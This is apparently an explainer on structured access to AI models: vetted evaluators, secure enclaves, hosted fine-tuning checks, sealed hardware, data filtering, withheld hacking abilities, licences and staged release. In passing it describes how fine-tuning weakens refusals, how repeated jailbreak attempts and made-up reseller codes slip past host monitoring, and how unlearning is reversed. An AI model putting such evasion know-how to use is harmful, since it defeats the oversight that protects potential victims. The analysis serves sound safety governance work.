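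Developers therefore have to rely on choosing evaluators carefully. Suppose one approved person in a thousand is dishonest. With 20 approved people, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 2 per cent. With 200 it is about 18 per cent, and with 2,000 about 86 per cent. Publishing the weights would still be much riskier, because any dishonest person could get a copy, whereas the developer can close an evaluator's account at any time. But the risk grows with the number of approved people, which is a reason to give the versions without refusals to a small group and offer a much larger group of scientists an interface like NDIF's, with the refusals and filters left on.

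Charnock and colleagues recommend controls that other industries use with outside inspectors, including confidentiality agreements, accounts that close automatically, records of every operation, and supervised rooms on the developer's premises. These measures should deter someone with a professional reputation to lose, but a government spy has less to fear from breaking a contract. The controls also don't erase what evaluators remember, so someone who tests several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

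### Secure enclaves

Evaluators also have a reason to hide their test questions from developers, who could train their next models to do well on them. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a machine whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. In principle, the developer could load encrypted weights into the enclave, the evaluator could load encrypted questions, and each side would see only the results they had agreed to share.

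Charnock and colleagues list enclaves among the tools that could make white-box evaluation safe, but they don't think these tools are ready for reliable use at scale. The tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves also don't stop the results themselves from revealing information, so a host would still need to cap the results.

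Hiding the evaluator's questions from the developer also prevents the developer from monitoring how the evaluator uses the model. A dishonest evaluator could then use the enclave to get the unmonitored access that hosting was supposed to prevent. To avoid this, both sides could approve the test program beforehand and let only scores leave the enclave. That suits a fixed test, but not an evaluator who wants to explore and follow up surprising results.

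### Who pays and who decides

The developer bears most of the cost of research access. It must build and secure the interface, supply computing power, and assign staff to supervise the evaluators. Longer evaluations can also delay a release, and the model may change so much before then that the evaluators have tested a different model from the one the public gets. Bucknall and Trager suggest running the research interface as a separate service if its security checks would slow down the commercial one. A separate service would add to the expense. Researchers and the public get much of the benefit, so developers are likely to offer less access than would be worthwhile overall. Charnock and colleagues think common standards would shorten negotiations, and note that companies already pay for voluntary assessments in other areas.

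A developer that controls access to its model also decides who can scrutinize it. It might turn down a researcher because of a real security concern or because it expects an embarrassing result, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Bucknall and Trager propose that a board independent of the company's own research should decide who gets access, though they admit that it would be hard to settle who counts as a researcher and how much to trust each one. Shevlane addresses the complaint that structured access concentrates power over how people use a model. He argues that open release doesn't share out that power, because it lets each person use the model as they like but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He thinks governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead of the developer.

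Bau proposes that a neutral organisation host the models, so that neither developers nor their competitors run the service. NSF already does this for open-weight models. To host a closed model, the organisation would need its own copy of the weights, which would give thieves another place to attack.

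## Hosted fine-tuning

Some businesses, like scientists, want to change a model that someone else hosts. An insurer might want a model that sorts claims letters into its own 40 categories, and a publisher might want one that always writes in its house style. Several hosts sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the training data, and the host trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights.

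### How a customer changes a model the host keeps

A typical job has four steps.

1. The customer writes examples, each pairing a question with the reply the model should give, and uploads them.
2. The host trains the finished model (the base model) on these examples by the usual gradient method. It normally leaves the base weights alone and changes only an adapter.
3. The host stores the adapter and gives the customer a name or address for the tuned model.
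4. When the customer sends a request to that address, the host runs the base model and the adapter together and returns the reply.

Google Cloud, the part of Google that sells access to its Gemini models, works this way. The usual type of adapter comes from a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the base model multiplies the activations it receives, x, by a grid of weights, W. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes the adapter as two small grids that modify those weights while the model is running. If the two grids are A and B, the layer computes

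layer output = W × x + B × (A × x)

and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, A reduces the 4,096 activations to 32 numbers and B expands these back to 4,096. The two small grids together contain 262,144 weights, or 1.6 per cent as many as W.

Adapters take up tens of megabytes, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, and a host can swap them without reloading the base model. At 50 megabytes each, the adapters of 10,000 customers would fit in 500 gigabytes, while 10,000 full copies of a 200-gigabyte model would need 2,000 terabytes. One customer's training also does not change the weights that serve everyone else. An adapter is useless by itself because it contains only corrections to weights that the customer doesn't have.

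For tasks with no single right answer to copy, hosts offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies questions and a rule for scoring answers. The model writes several answers to each question, the rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### How the services differ

What a customer can do with a hosted fine-tuning service depends largely on whether they control only the data or also the training steps, whether they can download the result, and which models they can tune.

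| | OpenAI | Google Cloud (Gemini) | Tinker (Thinking Machines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer controls | Examples or a scoring rule | Examples or a scoring rule, and a few settings | Data, the measure of error and the training procedure |
| Can the customer download the result? | No, they call it by its ID | No, it runs at an address in Google's cloud | Yes |
| Models | GPT-4.1 family for training on examples | Flash models of the Gemini 3 generation | Open-weight models |
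| Status in late 2026 | Closing | Expanding | Open |

OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends a minimum of 100 to 500. Google's customers can also choose the size of the adapter, the number of passes through the data and the size of each training update, but they cannot rewrite the training procedure.

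Tinker, a service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives customers much more control. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Tinker launched in October 2025 to spare developers the work of managing hardware. Customers write their own training loop and decide what counts as an error, while Tinker runs the calculations on its machines. Thinking Machines lists models with 1 billion to over 1 trillion weights and lets customers download what they have trained and run it elsewhere.

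OpenAI is ending its hosted fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Nobody will be able to start a new job from 6 January 2027. On 14 January OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including every version customers have tuned. It gives no reason in its announcement.

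According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, tuning for three smaller Gemini 3 models left its trial phase on 19 October 2026, and tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November, eleven weeks after the model's release. Google released several Gemini 4 models that autumn without announcing tuning for any of them.

### The host's checks, in order

The host first checks the customer. It can see who is paying, how long they have had an account and what they have used it for, but it can't see their intentions or tell a thief with a stolen key from the company that owns it. OpenAI's restrictions, whatever the reason for them, have left it only with customers who have an account history. Some hosts screen customers more strictly before offering them models with fewer restrictions. Google requires approval for versions of Gemini 4 for defensive security work.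 Since September 2026, it has also run a trial offering verified organisations Claude models with Anthropic's default limits on security work lifted. A security team that gets such a model may not need to retrain one itself.

Next the host screens the training data. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, scans the file automatically. If harmful content exceeds a set severity, Microsoft stops the job, names the categories of harm and doesn't charge for it. Screening lets the host check the whole file before training starts, and a file of 50 examples is short enough for a person to read. But the host can learn little about the customer's purpose from the data, because a company training a model to recognise fraudulent emails needs fraudulent emails in its file. Nor can the host predict every effect of the training, since even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.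 With reinforcement fine-tuning, the file may contain no model answers, so the host has to examine the scoring rule too.

Data screening can also stop honest customers. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe although each example had passed the company's public moderation API. OpenAI may have found a problem in the file as a whole or made a mistake.

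After training, the host tests the tuned model. OpenAI checks it in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. This catches weakened refusals whether or not the customer intended them. But none of the categories is specific to hacking or biology, though the one for illicit advice may cover part of both. The tests also measure what the model is willing to say, so they might not detect that training had made it more skilled, which is the other way modification can add risk.

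The result of any such test depends on the questions in it. If a tuned model gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000, a test of 200 questions drawn from the same mix would produce no harmful answers 82 per cent of the time.

Monitoring continues once the customer starts using the model. The host sees the requests and replies, as with any hosted model, and it can watch accounts that have tuned models more closely. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may cut off users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious. When OpenAI suspects abuse, it may also hold back a reply while it runs further checks. It can block individual users too, but only if the business that built the product attaches a code to each one. Google introduced similar codes on 11 November 2026, partly for companies that resell access. A reseller that wants to hide its customers can leave the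 codes out or make them up.

As a last resort, the host can withdraw the tuned model. Deleting one adapter takes effect immediately and affects only one customer, so it is far less disruptive than withdrawing a model that everyone uses. The customer still has the training data and every reply collected so far, and can take the data to another host or use it to tune an open-weight model on their own machines.

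### What studies found and what hosts did

Studies from 2023 to 2025 found that customers could weaken a closed model's safeguards through hosted fine-tuning, sometimes without meaning to. They also found that checks that judge each example or reply separately can miss harmful tuning. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) gives this limitation as the reason for its work on defences.

Hosts now combine several of these checks. The newer codes for individual users help them connect one person's requests, which they can't do by judging each reply separately. The documentation doesn't show how often the combination works. Hosts could publish how many jobs they reject and how many tuned models they withdraw for misuse, but these numbers would leave out the cases they missed.

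The most drastic change is OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service. It is unclear whether the research prompted this, because OpenAI kept the service open for years after the first of these studies and could have commercial reasons for closing it, such as newer models that need less tuning.

### Why the risk depends on the host

A customer of hosted fine-tuning can modify the model but cannot use it unobserved, keep it permanently or run it at unlimited volume. Anyone who wants to do harm with the modified model must therefore do so through the host. If that is right, the added risk depends mainly on how well the host oversees its use. Some parts of this argument are stronger than others.

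The claim about modification is mostly true. Customers of OpenAI and Google can't edit individual weights or remove parts of the model, and the host decides which models they can train and how. These limits matter to researchers, many of whom need to choose their own training objective, but they matter less for preventing misuse, because ordinary fine-tuning has been enough to weaken safeguards.

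The clearest advantage of hosting over releasing the weights is that the host can monitor use, because customers can run a closed model only on machines the host controls. A no-logging contract weakens this advantage. Combining such a contract with fine-tuning removes two protections at once, so a host has good reason to refuse the combination or screen those customers more carefully.

Customers can't keep a fine-tuned model permanently either. Under OpenAI's timetable, a company that spent months tuning GPT-4.1 will lose its model on 14 January 2027, even if it has done nothing wrong. It can keep only the model's replies, which could help it distil a weaker copy.

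The claim about volume is the weakest. For Gemini 3 and later models, requests to a tuned model cost 1.5 times as much as requests to the base model, and since 4 November 2026 Google has also sold reserved capacity for tuned models. A customer with money can therefore generate a great deal of text, and per-account caps are no more effective against someone with thousands of accounts than they were in the distillation campaigns.

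Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded in January 2024 that fine-tuning services bring the risk profile of closed models closer to that of open ones. How much closer depends on the host. With the invented figures used earlier, modifying the model adds 0.075 to a harmful project's chance of success under a strict host and 0.675 under a weak one.

Those figures leave out the checks that come before use. Suppose the weak host stops nine harmful jobs in ten by screening data and testing models, and that a person who fails gives up on modifying the model. The added risk then falls from 0.675 to about 0.07, slightly below the strict host's figure. But if the person can try ten times, each with an independent one in ten chance of getting through, they manage to modify the model 65 per cent of the time and the added risk rises to about 0.44. Screening data and testing models therefore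 achieve little unless the host also recognises people who come back, so the first check is more important than it looks.

A host can also reduce the risk by choosing which models to offer. Anyone can already modify an open-weight model without supervision, so tuning a closed model adds risk only to the extent that the closed model is more useful for a given harm. OpenAI offers training on examples for only one family of models, from April 2025, and Google offers it for only its smaller models. Neither company lets the public tune its best models. If open-weight models were just as useful to a criminal as the models these companies let the public tune, even a careless host would add little risk by selling tuning access to them.

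### When customers can download the adapter

Thinking Machines' Tinker seems to be a counterexample, because its customers can download their adapters and run them wherever they like. The company could still apply the first three of the five checks and monitor use on its own machines, but it cannot monitor use elsewhere or withdraw an adapter once a customer has downloaded it.

The same download from OpenAI would be of very little use, because the customer couldn't get the weights the adapter was trained for. (It might reveal something about the model's design, since the dimensions of A and B match those of the layer they modify.) Tinker's adapters work elsewhere only because the base models are public. Anyone who downloads one of those models already has every affordance, so the risk from unobserved use and permanent possession comes from the release of the base model. Tinker adds only the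 risk from whatever help it gives with modification.

Hosted fine-tuning reduces the work of training, which could still matter for very large models. Thinking Machines has published a very large model of its own, Inkling, which has 975 billion weights according to Product Hunt's listing, *Tinker*. At two bytes per weight, it takes up nearly two terabytes. Few people have machines that can hold it, let alone train it, and Tse and colleagues expected this kind of obstacle to confine misuse of the largest open models mainly to well-resourced groups. A hosted training service removes part of that obstacle. Running the model afterwards still takes a lot of hardware, but Thinking Machines suggests that customers take their trained weights to another company that serves models. That company then decides whether to monitor how people use the modified model.

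## Handing over weights with some affordances withheld

Tinker's customers can download an adapter because the model it modifies is already public. A developer that wants to keep a model closed can also hand over its weights, if something limits what the recipient can do with them. A hospital or ministry might want this because its records are not allowed to leave the building.

| Means | What it withholds | From whom |
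|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | Reading the weights, changing them and keeping them for good | The customer who owns the machine |
| Training that resists modification | Cheap modification | Holders who lack the data, money or skill to overcome it |
| Removing an ability before release | That ability, but none of the five affordances | Every holder, until someone teaches it back |
| Licence | Whatever its terms forbid | Holders who fear a lawsuit |
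| Vetted download | All five affordances | Everyone the developer hasn't approved |
| Staged release | All five affordances, for a time | The public, until the last stage |

### Sealed hardware

Encryption protects weights while they are being sent, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to use them, and its owner can then copy them from memory. Sealed hardware, which its makers call confidential computing, decrypts the weights in a part of the machine that the owner can't look into.

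1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each processor.
2. The developer gives the customer the weights in encrypted form.
3. When the machine starts, the processor sets up a sealed area, loads the developer's software into it and computes a fingerprint of that software.
4. The processor signs the fingerprint with its built-in key and sends it to a checking service. This step is called remote attestation.
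5. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches the approved software, the developer sends the key that unlocks the weights. Only the sealed area can receive it.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and answers requests, while the hardware keeps everything outside the sealed area encrypted.

The customer can switch the machine off but can't replace its software with a program that prints out the weights, because the software's fingerprint would change and the machine would never receive the decryption key.

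Google sells a Gemini model in this form, for use on the customer's own premises. According to Google Cloud, the model is Gemini 2.5 Flash and runs only on a particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators. The customer buys the server and gives Google the server's identification numbers, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The customer's staff then send requests to an address on their own network. Dell states that the model and data stay encrypted from main memory to the accelerators' memory.

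Google apparently cannot see what customers do with the model. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* promises that all data stays on the customer's premises and local network, and Hecht, in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, adds that nobody can view or alter the prompts, though both companies are describing their own products. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the system gives the customer's managers audit logs and control over who has access. Managers can therefore oversee how employees use the model, but nobody oversees a customer that wants to misuse it as an organisation.

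Google can probably withdraw the model, though. The sealed software needs a constant internet connection to prove that nobody has altered it. If it loses its connection to Google for more than 30 minutes, it shuts down until the connection returns. Google describes this as a fault for the customer to resolve with its representative, but Google could presumably cause the same shutdown by refusing the connection. A foreign ministry that bought such a machine to avoid depending on an American host would still be exposed to an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline.

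Google also sells an air-gapped version of its cloud for networks with no outside connection. Staff carry the software in on a portable drive, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google therefore relies largely on a contract to withdraw access. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, customers must stop using the software and delete every copy when their subscription ends, and Google may suspend a customer who neglects security. Customers must also limit access to Google's models to a reasonable number of staff who need it, keep the machines in secured rooms and report any breach. These duties suggest that Google doesn't rely on technology alone to protect the weights. If Google can't reach a customer's machines, a suspension works only if the customer obeys it, unless the software also needs a licence that Google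 renews regularly.

How much withholding affordances reduces misuse depends on what the customer can still do. In the worked example, whose figures are invented, a harmful project succeeds with probability 0.95 when someone can both modify the model and use it unobserved. On a sealed machine the customer can't modify the model, so the probability falls to 0.2. That is still ten times the strict host's 0.02, because the developer no longer sees the requests. The 0.2 figure also assumes one attempt per project. Ten independent jailbreak attempts would raise it to about 0.89.

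A developer could narrow that gap by putting its filters inside the sealed area. The customer couldn't remove them, as any holder of ordinary weights can, because changing them would alter the fingerprint. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's release includes tools for detecting harmful content, but describes them as a way for customers to enforce their own policies.

Fine-tuning would undo much of the benefit. Google's air-gapped terms cover models that a customer has fine-tuned from Google's own, and they bar Google from accessing those tuned models. If a sealed system let customers train on any data they liked, with nobody checking the data or the tuned model, the customer could both modify the model and use it unobserved, and the 0.95 would apply again. Keeping the weights secret would still protect the developer's business, but it would do little to protect anyone the customer meant to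 harm.

Sealing also depends on the security of the chips. The machine's owner can work on it undisturbed for as long as they like, and security researchers have extracted secrets from earlier generations of sealed processors. An attacker who succeeded once could copy the weights and would then have every affordance. This risk is smaller with a bank than with a state intelligence agency, which has the skill to try and little reason to fear the consequences of breaching a contract.

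Tse and colleagues consider hardware-based methods promising for open-weight models but not yet demonstrated on the largest ones. Google's product doesn't show that these methods would work for open-weight models, because it runs one model on one certified machine for customers Google has dealt with in person. A public release would have to work on whatever hardware people already own, most of which can't seal the weights.

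### Training that resists modification

Most people who download a model can read its weights, but the developer can still try to make those weights hard to modify for harmful uses. The usual methods are applied after training. The best known is unlearning, which tries to suppress something the model has already learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that recent research had reversed unlearning techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. They thought that keeping the unwanted material out of the original training was more robust.

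The best evidence for this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

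The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model listed the key terms in 24,453 specialist documents, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. Nearly 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set contained too few of them to need further checking. In the second, a small classifier could identify which of the rest were really about the unwanted topics. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training documents and 9.4 per cent of those used in a shorter final phase.

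They measured knowledge with the same kind of multiple-choice biology test that Che and colleagues used on unlearned models. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens, whereas Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks never needed more than 16 updates to restore unlearned knowledge. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

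The difference makes sense if unlearning only hides knowledge, while a filtered model never learned it and has to be taught the missing facts one by one. An attacker can still do that. The 300 million tokens amount to about one 1,800th of the text in the models' original training, so an attacker who needed several times as much would still pay far less for training than the developer did. The harder part may be finding enough accurate text on the subject. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this onerous. A published figure for tamper resistance therefore measures how much effort an attack takes, and because the test ended at 10,000 updates, it doesn't show whether the safeguards would survive more.

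Filtered models can also be misused without any further training. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. OpenAI traced much of the biology gain in its modified gpt-oss to a browser and the loss of refusals, and filtering would prevent neither. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics, helped stop models from using supplied information. But none of the defences they tested stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it that information.

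Results on larger models are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, which has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, but Casper and colleagues report that this filtering was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on how developers filter the data, though they can't compare the two cases closely because developers' documentation often omits how much data the filter removed. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, the *Deep Ignorance* results may not carry over to the models that matter most for misuse.

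Filtering training data might also make a model less useful to honest users, such as a hospital studying infections. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, so their models also lost ordinary biology that shared vocabulary with the dangerous kind. The developer has to choose what to leave out before training and may learn only afterward that the filter failed. Retraining a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and so could training a separate unfiltered version for trusted users. Tse and colleagues mention recent work that tries to avoid a second training run by confining chosen abilities to separate modules during training. The developer could then host the whole model and publish it without those modules, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

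### Removing hacking abilities before release

Data filtering suits biology because few users need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary work, since a person who can find and fix flaws in software can usually exploit them. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems of data filtering.

Several Chinese developers have tried to weaken their models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced these abilities in its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Recent models from both companies and from Alibaba have also become better at defence. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI instead carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This leaves the model's abilities intact but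 makes them less useful to attackers, at least against organisations that acted on the warnings.

How hard the Tencent and Moonshot changes are to undo depends on how the companies made them, which Ding and Anderson don't describe. If the companies trained the models to decline hacking requests, or suppressed the skill afterwards, the evidence on refusals and unlearning suggests that anyone with the weights could restore the ability with little effort. If they kept attack techniques out of the training data, restoring it should take more work. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well but wasn't perfect. A model that still programs very well may relearn hacking faster than a model without biology knowledge relearns biology, though nobody seems to have measured this.

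Earlier models that are already public also limit the benefit. People who want the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 can keep using it, so weakening Kimi K3.1 Pro prevents attackers from gaining more capability but doesn't reduce what they can already do. The benefit would grow as K3 fell behind newer models, provided that other developers of open-weight models also withheld hacking skills.

Alibaba went further and released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Users can't download or customise the full version, so Alibaba has withheld all five affordances from everyone outside the company. Qwen has been among the most downloaded families of open-weight models, so the change affects many honest users. Ding and Anderson don't quote a reason from the company, which may simply want to sell access.

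According to Ding and Anderson, the changes at Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba followed a proposal that China's Ministry of Commerce announced in October. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. It could also limit the deployment abroad of language models that officials judged "world-leading". In early November, the National Development and Reform Commission said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

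Such a ban would heavily affect open weights, because a model that anyone can download is available abroad as soon as it is released. A government can't enforce an export rule on copies that are already out, so the rule has to work by changing what developers publish, and developers appear to have made that change before it became law. Preventing misuse may not be the only aim. Charles Li, the TeamT5 analyst, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. That motive would lead officials to keep strong models at home even when they pose little danger, and it gives them no reason to weaken the versions that Chinese organisations use.

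### Licences, vetted downloads and staged release

A licence forbids certain uses of the weights without changing the weights themselves. It can influence a company with a legal department and assets to lose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes how little effect it has otherwise. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this. Tse and colleagues also note that when people modify a model and upload the result, the original licence restrictions often don't come with it, so a later user may not know they exist.

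Vetted downloads control who gets the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose them as one tier of a system in which a model's openness depends on its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded set danger thresholds but would clearly benefit science, only credentialed researchers could download its weights. They compare this to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to volunteers' health data on condition that they protect it. Other researchers could experiment on the model in an isolated sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier.

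Two later proposals also sort models by risk. Tse and colleagues use three zones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* uses three tiers named after what people use the models for, and regulators rather than developers would assign them. A model goes into the highest tier indicated by any one of its ability, its autonomy, the field it serves, or its declared use and safety record.

| Proposal | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
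|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Open download | Download for vetted researchers, sandbox for others | Possibly no access for most of the world |
| Tse and colleagues | Open download | Staged release, vetted access or hosting only | Release suspended |
| MAIAM | Open download | Open or vetted download, or hosting, with tighter checks as ability rises | Hosting or structured access for vetted organisations |

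The middle column groups arrangements with very different risks. A researcher in a sandbox can inspect the weights and perhaps modify them, and the host can end the session. A researcher with a vetted download permanently gets all five affordances, as does anyone they give a copy to.

One leak ends the restriction on who has the weights, as it did for Meta's first LLaMA model. The developer can't tell how many people have the leaked file, and later screening can't affect them. The protection therefore depends on the most careless approved recipient. Developers could hide a different mark in each recipient's copy so that they could trace a leak to its source. Tse and colleagues say that marks in the weights can survive modification but that people can defeat them with some effort. The marks might make an approved laboratory more careful, but they can't bring back leaked copies.

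Tiers also need agreement among developers. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Restricting downloads of one model withholds very little if everyone can download another with equal abilities.

Staged release withholds the weights only temporarily. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, citing the risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report that selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

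The delay helps if defenders use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can find a set of software flaws and that maintainers fix 2 per cent of the remaining ones each day. After a 30-day head start, 55 per cent of the flaws would remain, and after 60 days, 30 per cent. The same delay would achieve much less in biology, where defences take far longer to develop. The hosted stage also gives the developer a chance to notice unexpected misuse and cancel the release of the weights. But the developer sees only what people do while they are being monitored, and someone who intends to remove the model's refusals has good reason to wait for the weights.

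### The technical limit

Anyone who has readable weights can inspect them, modify them, run them unobserved as much as their hardware allows, and keep them, even if the developer tries to withhold some of these abilities. They can get around a restriction in the software that runs the model by using different software, and if the developer trained the restriction into the weights, they can train the weights further. A contract restrains only holders who are willing to keep it or afraid to break it. Choosing recipients carefully makes such holders more likely but doesn't restrain the others.

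That leaves a developer with two ways to withhold something from a holder who won't cooperate. It can seal the weights so that the holder can't read them, or it can leave an ability out of the model. Leaving an ability out also withholds it from defenders and researchers, lasts only until somebody pays to train it back in, and does nothing about abilities the developer didn't think to remove.

A developer can also restrict particular uses of a sealed machine, because the machine runs the developer's software. The software could limit the number of tokens per day, apply filters, or report suspicious requests to the developer. Reporting requests would remove the privacy that led the hospital to buy the machine, but filters and a daily limit could reduce the risk of misuse without sending any of the hospital's records out.
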